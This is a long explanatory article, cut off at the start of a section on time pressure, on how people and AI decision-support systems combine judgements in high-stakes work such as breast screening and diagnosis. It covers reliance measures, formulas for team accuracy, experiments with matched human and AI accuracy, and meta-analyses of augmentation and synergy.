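# Human-AI decision-making in high-stakes work such as healthcare and military use

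## What a joint decision with AI is and what makes it high-stakes

Doctors, military officers, judges and loan officers increasingly have an AI system's judgement available when they make decisions. A joint decision is one to which both a person and an AI system contribute a judgement, whoever has the final say; some researchers call this co-decision-making. In high-stakes work, the AI is usually a decision-support system, which is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) argues for keeping the person in charge in fields such as healthcare and aviation because letting software act alone there raises legal and ethical problems, and because AI systems still handle unfamiliar inputs and unspoken context badly.

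A human-AI team, or human-agent team, is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on a shared task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, on AI in military operations, rejects the assumption that the members of such a team have the same authority or responsibility.

### The steps of a joint decision

Breast screening in north-east Scotland is a clear example. In the UK, two radiologists read every screening mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which the health service in Grampian also ran an AI tool called Mia on the same images between February and October 2023. The radiologists could not see Mia's output while they worked. Human reviewers saw it only when the radiologists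 had decided against recall but Mia recommended recall.

In the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, Yvonne Cook, a woman in her sixties, describes having a routine mammogram in May 2023. A letter called her back, and clinic staff told her that the AI analysis had picked something up. A scan confirmed a small but aggressive tumour, and surgeons first operated that December.

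Her case had five steps. The radiologists made a first judgement not to recall her, but the software's advice was to do so. Reviewers then made a comparison by going back to the images with the suspicious area marked, and made the final choice to recall her. The follow-up scan provided feedback by showing that the advice had been right.

The comparison can be very quick. Mia's output conflicted with the radiologists' decision for 1,345 of the 10,889 women, and in 63% of those cases the reviewers took no more than half a minute. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. In 30% of the cases they did not recall, the area Mia had marked showed benign features. In just over half, they decided against recall because earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Mia had no access to patients' histories, according to the BBC's *NHS AI test spots tiny cancers missed by doctors*, so it flagged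 cysts that earlier scans had shown to be harmless. Even the reviews that took no more than half a minute found three of the 11 cancers.

The cases differed much more in how soon feedback came. Cook learned the truth at her next appointment. For the 1,290 women whom the reviewers did not recall, feedback may come only at the next routine mammogram three years later, or when a lump appears. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have that follow-up data.

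Laboratory researchers use a simplified version of the same sequence, called the judge-advisor design. A participant (the judge) decides alone, sees the advice, then confirms or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used such a sequence. Recording the first answer lets researchers tell whether a person who agrees with the AI was influenced by it or had already reached the same answer.

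*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* reports that some experienced melanoma clinicians open the AI only when they remain unsure after their own examination, so they get its advice mainly on hard cases. In other workflows the advice comes first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In the physician-first arm, the doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the system listed where its assessment agreed with theirs and where it differed. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so, so some of its apparent second opinions may have repeated the doctors' own answers.

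### What "high-stakes" bundles together

The stakes of a decision are how much is lost if it is wrong, and who bears the loss. Calling a decision "high-stakes" usually implies several other features too, and it can have some of these without the others.

| Feature | The question | A case where it parts from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of error | How bad is the worst likely mistake? | A tenfold dosing error can kill, yet any colleague can recheck the arithmetic. |
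| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the choice? | Deleting the only copy of some holiday photographs is final, but nobody gets hurt. |
| Who bears the harm | Does the decider suffer, or someone else? | An investor can lose a fortune that belongs to nobody else. |
| Time available | How long can the decider take? | A speed-chess player has seconds and risks only a game. |
| Expertise to check | Who could spot a wrong answer? | Dating a medieval manuscript takes a specialist, and a mistake injures no one. |
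| Delay before the outcome | When does the truth come out? | An anaesthetist sees blood pressure fall within minutes; a screening service may wait three years. |
| Personal accountability | Who has to answer for the result? | A patient who chooses between two risky treatments answers to no one. |

The features tend to occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers and observed that risky tasks usually also require expertise. An experiment that compares cancer diagnosis with film recommendations therefore changes at least both the risk and the expertise required.

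The same difficulty arises in large-scale measurement. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate conversations with the chatbot Claude for irreversibility, visibility to outsiders and impact. It placed 12% of the conversations that contained a task to rate in the top tier, "high stakes". A task could qualify by being irreversible or by having a major public, financial or legal impact, so the tier includes tasks with little in common. The field of work is also a poor guide to the stakes, since personal health and lifestyle guidance scored lower on average than software development. The figures are rough because the team tuned the instructions for each rating on only ten hand-labelled conversations.

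Irreversibility raises the stakes of a decision separately from severity, because whoever makes an irreversible commitment under uncertainty gives up the chance to wait and learn more. A calculation that compares only expected results at the moment of choice leaves out the value of that chance. *Metis AI* (2026) takes this argument from the economists Dixit and Pindyck. The paper also notes that a task can be irreversible without any formal accountability.

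The two possible mistakes in one decision can also differ in how reversible they are. In cancer screening, about four in five recalled women turn out not to have cancer. A needless recall causes worry and sometimes leads to an invasive test, but a clear result largely ends the harm. A missed tumour keeps growing, and the lost time cannot be recovered by finding it later.

There is some evidence that people respond to these features separately. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used a general-purpose AI agent on several tasks. They reacted to the task the researchers had framed as highest-stakes much as they did to the low-stakes tasks, but a different task made them withdraw trust and want to confirm the agent's actions. The researchers suspect that irreversibility or a commitment to outsiders made the difference, but the tasks differed in too many ways to confirm this. The result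 supports only the conclusion that high stakes alone were not enough to cause this reaction.

### Real and simulated stakes

The stakes in Grampian were real because a wrong choice could shorten a woman's life by years. Few experiments can have stakes like these, and researchers have two substitutes for them.

Researchers can simulate high stakes with pay or a story. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recruited 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. They chose this task partly because a wrong answer has no personal effect on the participant, and then added pressure. In the baseline condition, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In another, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In a third, participants earned the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

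*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) varied the stakes through both money and framing. Participants looked at images of invented creatures made of blocks and diagnosed a fictional bone disease. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and stood to lose a £4.50 bonus; the other read that it was mild and stood to lose £1.50. (Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50.) It is uncertain whether the framing worked. Both groups afterwards gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the question could hardly have detected a difference.

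The other substitute is a task from a high-stakes field without its real consequences. Everett and colleagues gave physicians written cases based on real patients and paid them up to $199 for an hour's session, but nobody's treatment depended on the answers. Those participants were at least experts, whereas many other studies use lay people, as did 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Lai and colleagues also found that experts seldom took part even when the task called for them, and they warn that findings from low-risk tasks may not generalise.

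Studies differ in which features from the table they preserve. Written cases keep the need for specialist knowledge. Experiments with a timer and a fine recreate time pressure and personal loss, but the loss amounts to cents and no third party gets hurt. Real practice keeps every feature but is the hardest to learn from, because researchers cannot plant wrong advice about patients or know every correct answer, as they can in an experiment with hotel reviews.

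### Augmentation, synergy and reliance

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 cases in 100 right, the AI alone gets 90, and the two together get 86. This is augmentation, because the doctor does better with the AI than alone. It is not synergy, which would require the pair to beat the better of the two working alone, in this case the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) found augmentation but no synergy on average, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports the same pattern with newer studies. Augmentation can be enough for a hospital that must have a doctor decide, but a hospital that could let the AI work alone also needs to know whether there is synergy.

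Averages like these do not show how the pair went wrong, so researchers look at reliance. Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Reliance is something a person does, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available.

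Two tendencies may lie behind such errors. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to be better. Haduong and Smith cite earlier work that found more aversion when the task was predicting how a speed date will go, which is subjective, than when it was predicting financial outcomes. A single mistake is not enough to show either tendency. For example, a radiologist who studies a scan for ten minutes and then accepts a wrong recommendation has over-relied on it, but probably not because of a failure to check.

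### Measuring reliance case by case

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that require the judge-advisor design. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first judgement is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people keep their first judgement when it is right and the advice is wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

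Take an invented set of 40 scans, each of which either shows a disease or does not:

| First judgement | AI advice | Scans | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | Right in all 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | Switches in 6 (right), refuses in 2 (wrong) |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Holds firm in 3 (right), switches in 5 (wrong) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Wrong in all 4 |

RAIR is 6/8, or 0.75, and RSR is 3/8, or 0.375. This reader takes good advice readily but has trouble resisting bad advice. The reader started with 28 right answers, gained 6 and lost 5 by switching, and finished with 29. The AI alone also got 28 right. If the reader had accepted all the good advice and rejected all the bad, the pair would have reached 36.

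When the person and the AI are equally accurate, as here, the cases where only the AI is right must equal in number those where only the person is right. Advice then improves the person's accuracy only if RAIR and RSR add up to more than 1, provided that nobody changes an answer that the advice confirms. Always following the AI gives a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and always ignoring it gives the reverse, so neither improves accuracy.

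Both measures leave out the 24 scans on which the reader's first judgement and the advice agreed, because agreement doesn't show whether the reader relied on the advice or on their own judgement. An older count includes these scans and treats every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. By that count, the invented reader over-relied 9 times, compared with 5 by the definition of Schemmer and colleagues. Johnson reports a rate of the older kind alongside RAIR and RSR, so figures for "over-reliance" from different studies may not be comparable.

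In their experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 online participants judge hotel reviews. When the advice came without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, so people mostly stuck with their first answer, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. These figures therefore describe how people treat unreliable advice, and software in use should be right more often.

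The same calculation is hard to make outside the laboratory, as the Scottish screening data show. If the radiologists and reviewers are treated as a single judge, and recall counts as correct only when the woman had cancer, the result depends on how many of the 1,290 women who were not recalled had cancer. If none did, the judge rejected 1,290 of 1,334 wrong recommendations, an RSR of about 97%, and accepted all 11 correct ones, a RAIR of 100%. If 11 of those women did have cancer, the RSR would still be about 97%, but the RAIR would fall to 50%.

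## When the human and the AI are equally competent

A person and an AI are equally competent at a task if they are about equally accurate when working alone, though they may err on different cases. If a hospital's doctors and software are equally competent, accuracy alone gives it no reason to choose one over the other, but combining them might be more accurate than using either alone.

### Why equal partners have the most to gain

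Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether or not to recall a patient. Assume that when the person and the AI agree, the team gives the answer they share. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right and the team must pick a side. Therefore:

team accuracy = P(both right) + s × P(they disagree)

P stands for the proportion of cases, and s is how often the team picks the right side of a disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but splits s into RAIR, the rate at which people accept right advice that contradicts them, and RSR, the rate at which they reject wrong advice that contradicts them. When the partners are equally accurate, s is the unweighted average of RAIR and RSR.

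Suppose the human and the AI are each right on 80% of cases and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is mistaken. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on the other 32%. If the team picks the right side in a share s of those disagreements, its accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32s. Settling them by coin toss makes s = 0.5 and gives an accuracy of 80%, the same as either partner alone. Picking the right side in three out of four disagreements raises accuracy to 88%.

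Always following an equally accurate AI gives s = 0.5, as does always ignoring it or tossing a coin. Any ability to tell who is right raises s above 0.5 and produces a gain of P(human and AI disagree) × (s − 0.5).

Independent errors are a generous assumption, because people and software often find the same cases hard. Suppose the partners are still right 80% of the time each, but are now both wrong on 12% of cases. They are both right on 72% and disagree on 16%, so team accuracy is 0.72 + 0.16s. Picking the right side three times in four now gives only 84%. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the general rule:

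P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For two partners with 80% accuracy, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so the correlation in the overlapping example is 0.5. Compared with independent errors, that correlation halves both the number of disagreements and the gain from any given s.

In high-stakes work, overlapping errors can also go unnoticed. If the human and the AI are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so nothing prompts anyone to look again. For example, the extra review in the Scottish screening project could not catch a tumour that both the radiologists and the AI system, Mia, had missed.

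If the partners are instead unequal, with accuracies of 90% and 70% and independent errors, they are both right on 63% of cases and disagree on 34%. Of those 34 percentage points, the better partner is right on 27 and the weaker on 7. Always siding with the better partner gives s = 27/34, or about 0.79, and the same 90% accuracy that partner achieves alone. To exceed 90%, the team must gain some of the 7 points without losing as many of the 27.

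| Partners | Both right | Disagree | Accuracy if s = 0.75 | s needed to beat the better partner | Accuracy if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80%, independent errors | 64% | 32% | 88% | above 0.50 | 96% |
| 80% and 80%, overlapping errors | 72% | 16% | 84% | above 0.50 | 88% |
| 90% and 70%, independent errors | 63% | 34% | 88.5% | above 0.79 | 97% |

A team's largest possible gain over its better partner is the share of cases in which that partner is wrong and the other is right. If their errors are independent, this share is (1 − b) × w, where b is the better partner's accuracy and w is the weaker partner's. For a given b, it rises with w and is largest when w equals b. The equal pair in the first row could gain up to 16 percentage points over either partner, compared with 7 over the better partner for the unequal pair. An experiment with equal partners therefore has the best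 chance of showing synergy. The unequal pair still has a slightly higher maximum possible accuracy, so this is not a reason to buy worse software.

### Experiments that matched the human and the AI

Most early experiments paired people with an AI that was clearly better than they were at the task. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that these people can improve just by following the advice every time, so it is unclear why a person should take part at all. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight earlier results in which AI explanations had helped people. The AI alone would have done better than the team in all eight. On one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI 87% and the team 75%.

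Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an ordinary participant. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of them, workers judged whether a beer or book review was positive or negative. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition.

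| Task | People alone, in pilot tests | AI alone | Effect of showing the AI's answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 87% | 84% | Accuracy of 89%, against 82% for unaided people in the main study |
| Book reviews | 85% | 84% | 2.2% better than unaided people, in relative terms |
| LSAT questions | 67% | 65% | 20.1% better than unaided people, in relative terms |

Every kind of team beat both the unaided people and the AI, so this is synergy. If the errors on beer reviews had been independent, 89% would correspond to an s of about 0.71. Any overlap in the errors would mean the teams picked even better than that.

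The AI's confidence scores probably account for much of the teams' gain in accuracy. In each review task, the AI got 8 of the 50 reviews wrong, but only 1 of the 25 on which it was more confident. A participant who copied the AI on those 25 and judged the rest alone with the usual 82% accuracy would get about 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%, the same as the beer teams. The match may be partly luck, since people may also find the low-confidence reviews harder. Some participants described a rule like this one. Of the 90 answers in a coded sample that mentioned using the confidence score, 27% stated a threshold below which the person distrusted the AI.

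Other groups also saw an explanation. In the simplest version, the screen highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer or, for LSAT questions, gave a short argument for it. Explanations did not significantly improve team accuracy. On beer reviews, teams with the simplest version scored 88%, against 89% for those who saw only the AI's confidence. People accepted the AI's answer more often when they saw a reason for it, which helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the average changed little. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, the simplest explanation lowered accuracy on the cases where the AI had erred.

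The team also tested an adaptive version, which gave arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. It made people less likely to agree with doubtful advice but didn't significantly improve their final accuracy, because people who doubted the AI still had to solve the question themselves. Explanations written by a person did no better than automatic ones.

Book reviews were an exception, since the simple explanation raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to see, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed them and became wary. About 30% of participants given book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of those given LSAT questions.

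Participants could learn this because they were shown after each answer in the review tasks whether they had been right. The screening reviewers in Scotland may wait three years to find out. The stakes were also low. Participants earned five cents for each correct review and a bonus of up to a dollar for high accuracy. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in high-stakes fields such as medical diagnosis.

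*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) reported a less encouraging result for nearly matched partners. People alone scored 61.9% and the AI 60%. The researchers gave each side information the other lacked, and they varied the time people got according to the AI's confidence. The teams scored 61% without explanations and 61.9% with them, no better than people alone. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its advice did clearly worse than people who had not. Part of that gap may be due to time, since the unaided group had 25 seconds per decision, longer than the teams had on average.

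#### Equal on average

In these studies, "matched" means that the average participant performs about as well as the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that teams outperformed an AI with 58% accuracy on average in every condition, but cautions that these averages mix people who started above the AI's level with people who started below it.

Suppose an AI is 80% accurate and a group of doctors also averages 80%, with half at 90% and half at 70%. If the doctors' errors are independent of the AI's, the formula shows that a doctor in the stronger half needs an s above 0.69 to beat the better partner, and one in the weaker half needs an s above 0.63. So although the group's average matches the AI's accuracy, no doctor in it can match the better partner by tossing a coin when they and the AI disagree. The stronger doctors should usually keep their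 own answer and the weaker ones should usually switch, but a doctor may not know which half they are in.

#### Who takes the lead

Equal ability does not guarantee equal influence. In the usual experiment, the person has the final say, and Berger and colleagues found that people mostly stay with their own first answer. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed this arrangement. A language model and a person each had a piece in a small maze, and the team won when either piece reached the target. On every turn, the model either moved its own piece or handed the move to the person.

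When the two pieces had equally long routes, three capable models made the first move themselves in 97.5% to 100% of games. When the person's route was two steps shorter, the same models gave the person the first move in about 80% of games. A fourth model, which could rarely solve the maze alone, did not treat the two cases differently.

Keeping the move did not hurt the team when the routes were equal, so the result does not prove a harmful bias. The partners were also not fully equal, because the model had a map of the whole maze and the person saw only the area around their own piece. All four human players co-wrote the paper. Still, the result suggests that when nothing favours either partner, the one that allocates the work may end up doing nearly all of it. No model opened a game by handing over the move without also recommending a direction.

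None of these matched experiments tested specialists on a high-stakes task. Studies that do test experts generally don't match the doctors' accuracy to the software's.

### What it takes to pick the right side

In the formula, s stands for everything about how the partners work together. In the broadest analysis of it, Berger and colleagues re-examined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. People disagreed with the AI on about a third of cases. They switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

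The AI was more accurate overall and was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. Weighting the two rates by how often each partner was right gives an s, the share of disagreements resolved correctly, of about 0.52. Always following the AI would have given 0.62. With equally accurate partners, the same two rates would give 0.57. If each partner were 80% accurate and their errors were independent, the pair would then be only about two percentage points more accurate than either partner alone.

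The low figure could mean that people are too stubborn or that they cannot tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues test these explanations with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures how well someone can tell two things apart separately from how readily they say yes. They found that people took too little advice and were also poor at telling right advice from wrong.

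Stubbornness matters much less when the partners are equally competent. Under the equal-variance model that Berger and colleagues use, someone just as able to tell right advice from wrong, but with no bias towards accepting or rejecting it, would accept about 58% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice. Their s would be just under 0.59, barely above 0.57. Encouraging people to trust the software more helps when it is better than they are, but when it is only as good, they need a way to tell which of its answers to trust.

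#### Confidence

When a doctor and an AI disagree, one possible guide is confidence. If the doctor is unsure and the AI is sure, the AI is more likely to be right, provided that confidence is a reliable sign of accuracy for both. For the AI, this takes more than calibration, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its confidence must also be higher on the answers it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An AI that is right on 66% of cases and reports 66% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help settle a disagreement.

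*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this by giving participants advice from AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Each increase of 0.1 was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in team accuracy relative to the better partner alone, so equally accurate AIs can differ considerably in their value as advisers.

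The person's confidence matters as well. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and several image-recognition networks name the objects in distorted pictures, then combined their answers with a statistical model. On the most distorted pictures, combining a person and a network without confidence ratings gave 64% accuracy. Adding the person's rating of low, medium or high raised this to 69%, adding the network's confidence instead raised it to 71%, and adding both raised it to 72%. A person weighing the same advice in their head might use less of the information in these ratings than the statistical model did.

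People may also be unable to make good use of an AI's confidence when it is poorly aligned with their own. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), participants guessed whether a card would be red or black, with help from an AI that was equally accurate for every group. A sensible player becomes more inclined to guess red when either their own confidence in red or the AI's increases. The researchers calculated that the best possible result for players who follow this principle was lower in groups where the AI's confidence was less well aligned with the participants' own, even though an ideal rule would have done about equally well in all the groups.

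*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that after people saw an AI's advice, their confidence in the final decision moved towards the AI's confidence, and moved more when they had accepted the recommendation. This is worrying in high-stakes work because a doctor's high confidence may reflect the AI's. Anyone who treats it as a separate human check would then be counting the same evidence twice. Asking for the doctor's confidence before showing the advice avoids this.

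#### Overlapping errors

Good confidence ratings are of little use if the partners hardly ever disagree. A human and an AI have an advantage over two humans because their judgments are less correlated. In Steyvers and colleagues' model, the correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with around 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network could therefore beat both two people and two networks, but only if their accuracies were within a fairly narrow range of each other. Beating those pairs is a different standard from synergy, but it leads to the same conclusion about equal competence.

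The same holds for doctors and language models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared their lists of possible diagnoses for written cases. Depending on the model, the AI's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, although most models were more accurate than the average physician.

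Bansal and colleagues found that the AI's errors overlapped with people's much more on book reviews than on the other tasks, and that the gain from combining the two was smallest there. Human and AI accuracy had been matched just as closely as on the other tasks, so similar accuracy alone does not guarantee that an AI will be useful to the person working with it.

Guo and colleagues argue that when the partners' errors are correlated above a certain level, no rule based on confidence can beat the better partner, because the few remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are guessing. They set this threshold at about the partners' shared accuracy, but that is an approximation for judges who are right only slightly more than half the time, and it should not be used to rule out gains for competent professionals. For their example of two radiologists who are each 75% accurate, with an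 error correlation of 0.8, it is safer to rely on the formula for disagreements. By that formula, the pair disagrees on only 7.5% of cases, so even picking the correct radiologist every time they disagree would add less than four percentage points to accuracy.

Overlapping errors also limit how much a second human opinion can help. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which the person and the AI judge separately and another person, who has not seen the AI's advice, breaks any tie. If all three were 80% accurate with independent errors, the tie-breaker would settle 80% of disagreements correctly (s = 0.8) and overall accuracy would be almost 90%. In the real data, the tie-breaker chose correctly in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong, because the tie-breaker tended to make the same errors as the AI. The procedure still beat ordinary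 AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. Much of that advantage seems to depend on the AI being more accurate than the first person. If each were right in half of the disagreements, the tie-breaker's s would be 0.59, hardly more than the 0.57 for people taking advice.

#### Experts who picked well

Trained people can do better than these averages suggest. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues showed 21 endoscopists from five countries 504 video clips of growths from real colonoscopies. The doctors judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer, first without the AI's diagnosis and then with it at least two weeks later. Laboratory analysis of the tissue supplied the correct answers.

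With the AI, the doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 39%. The odds were 3.48 times as high as before on growths where the AI was right, and fell by a factor of 1.85 where it was wrong. Overall, the doctors gained more from good advice than they lost to bad advice, and they did better with the AI than either did alone. Reverberi and colleagues found that the doctors weighed their own confidence in each case against how reliable the AI seemed on it.

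This is some of the best evidence that specialists can achieve synergy on a medical task. But the researchers did not set out to match the doctors and the AI, so the study does not test how equally competent partners perform together. The doctors also worked at their own pace on recorded clips, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

### What the meta-analyses found

Some experiments support each conclusion, so this section looks at two meta-analyses in detail. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the combination. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same three researchers in October 2026, uses AI agents to search for new studies and extract the results. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies.

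Both use Hedges' g, which puts results from different tasks on a common scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. In the beer-review experiment, unaided people averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 9 points, and teams averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The pooled standard deviation is about 7.3 points, so the 7-point gain gives a g of about 0.96. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative g for synergy means the combination did worse than the better partner alone.

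| | Vaccaro and colleagues | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Heterogeneity, I², for augmentation | 93.8% | 92.9% |
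| Heterogeneity, I², for synergy | 97.7% | 93.8% |

Both analyses found augmentation without synergy. The newer estimate of synergy uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. It also depends partly on a few unusual studies. When the researchers left out 8 of the 54 experiments behind the estimate, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remained statistically significant. For augmentation, smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, but a standard method for estimating missing studies found none.

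The last two rows of the table show that these averages have limited use. I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, and it is above 90% throughout. Some combinations did far better than average and others far worse, so a hospital cannot assume that its own system will perform near the average.

#### Relative competence

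Vaccaro and colleagues found that synergy depended heavily on which partner was better alone. The combination beat both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Augmentation, however, was larger when the AI was the stronger partner (g = 0.74). *AutoAnalysis* found the same pattern for augmentation in newer studies.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

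Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation: people tend to keep their own answers, and they made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. This habit lowers accuracy much more when the AI is the better partner. Suppose that on both tasks people accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, the average rates found by Berger and colleagues, and that errors were independent. People working with the AI would then score about 81% on the birds, just above people alone, and about 63% on the reviews, ten points below the AI. Both results match the direction of the observed ones without assuming any difference in judgement between the two groups. But the habit cannot explain the full 90% on the birds, which would require an s of about 0.86, so those participants must also have been good at recognising when the AI was right.

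Specialists who consult an AI can also be less accurate than the AI alone. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists reading mammograms were correct 61% of the time without consulting the AI and 65% when they consulted it, while the AI's suggestions were correct 73% of the time. Their accuracy was 78% when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

Neither meta-analysis reports a separate result for equal partners. The midpoint of 0.46 and −0.54, about zero, is not a reliable estimate because each figure averages over small and large gaps in competence. The method also slightly understates how well the combination does when the partners are closely matched. It compares the combination with whichever partner scored higher in the experiment, and when the two are equally competent, the higher score is partly luck. The matched experiments are therefore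 better evidence on equal competence, although they used low-stakes material such as beer reviews.

Averages of this kind do not rule out synergy in a particular setting. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people working with a language model on stock ordering scored about 10% higher than whichever did better without the other. Both the people and the model had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm. The result shows synergy with a recent AI on a decision task, but not that equally competent partners achieve it.

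#### How far to trust the patterns

The meta-analyses also looked for other features associated with better or worse results. In the 2024 data, for instance, human-AI combinations had performance losses on decisions but not on creative tasks, and in the 2026 data, dividing the labour was associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations, whereas *AutoAnalysis* found more augmentation in experiments that included them. The text that a chatbot writes to justify its answer may be more useful than highlighted words, but it is equally possible that the experiments with explanations differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more skilled participants.

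*AutoAnalysis* cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it tested each feature separately, although the features overlap between studies. It also did not correct for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that some of the patterns are due to chance. *AutoAnalysis* presents them as hypotheses for new experiments. One pattern, that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, is relevant to nearly all the matched studies.

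AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and extracted the numbers, so any eligible study they wrongly rejected would be missing from the analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent from a different model family check separate samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of those made after full reading, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small, and two AI models can agree because they make the same mistake.

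For medicine, the choice of studies may matter more than any extraction errors. *AutoAnalysis* includes only generative AI, which leaves out conventional image classifiers like those hospitals use to read scans. Of the two meta-analyses, only the 2024 one covers them, and its studies end in June 2023.

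## How higher stakes and time pressure change the use of AI advice

Little was at stake in most of the experiments described so far. A doctor who knows that a mistake could kill someone may treat an AI's advice differently from an online worker judging beer reviews, and there are three competing predictions about how.

Higher stakes might make people check the AI's advice more carefully, because a mistake would do more harm. They might also make people rely more on the AI, because fear of a mistake makes them doubt their own judgement or want to share the blame. Or people might ask a human expert instead, which would be algorithm aversion if they knew the AI was better.

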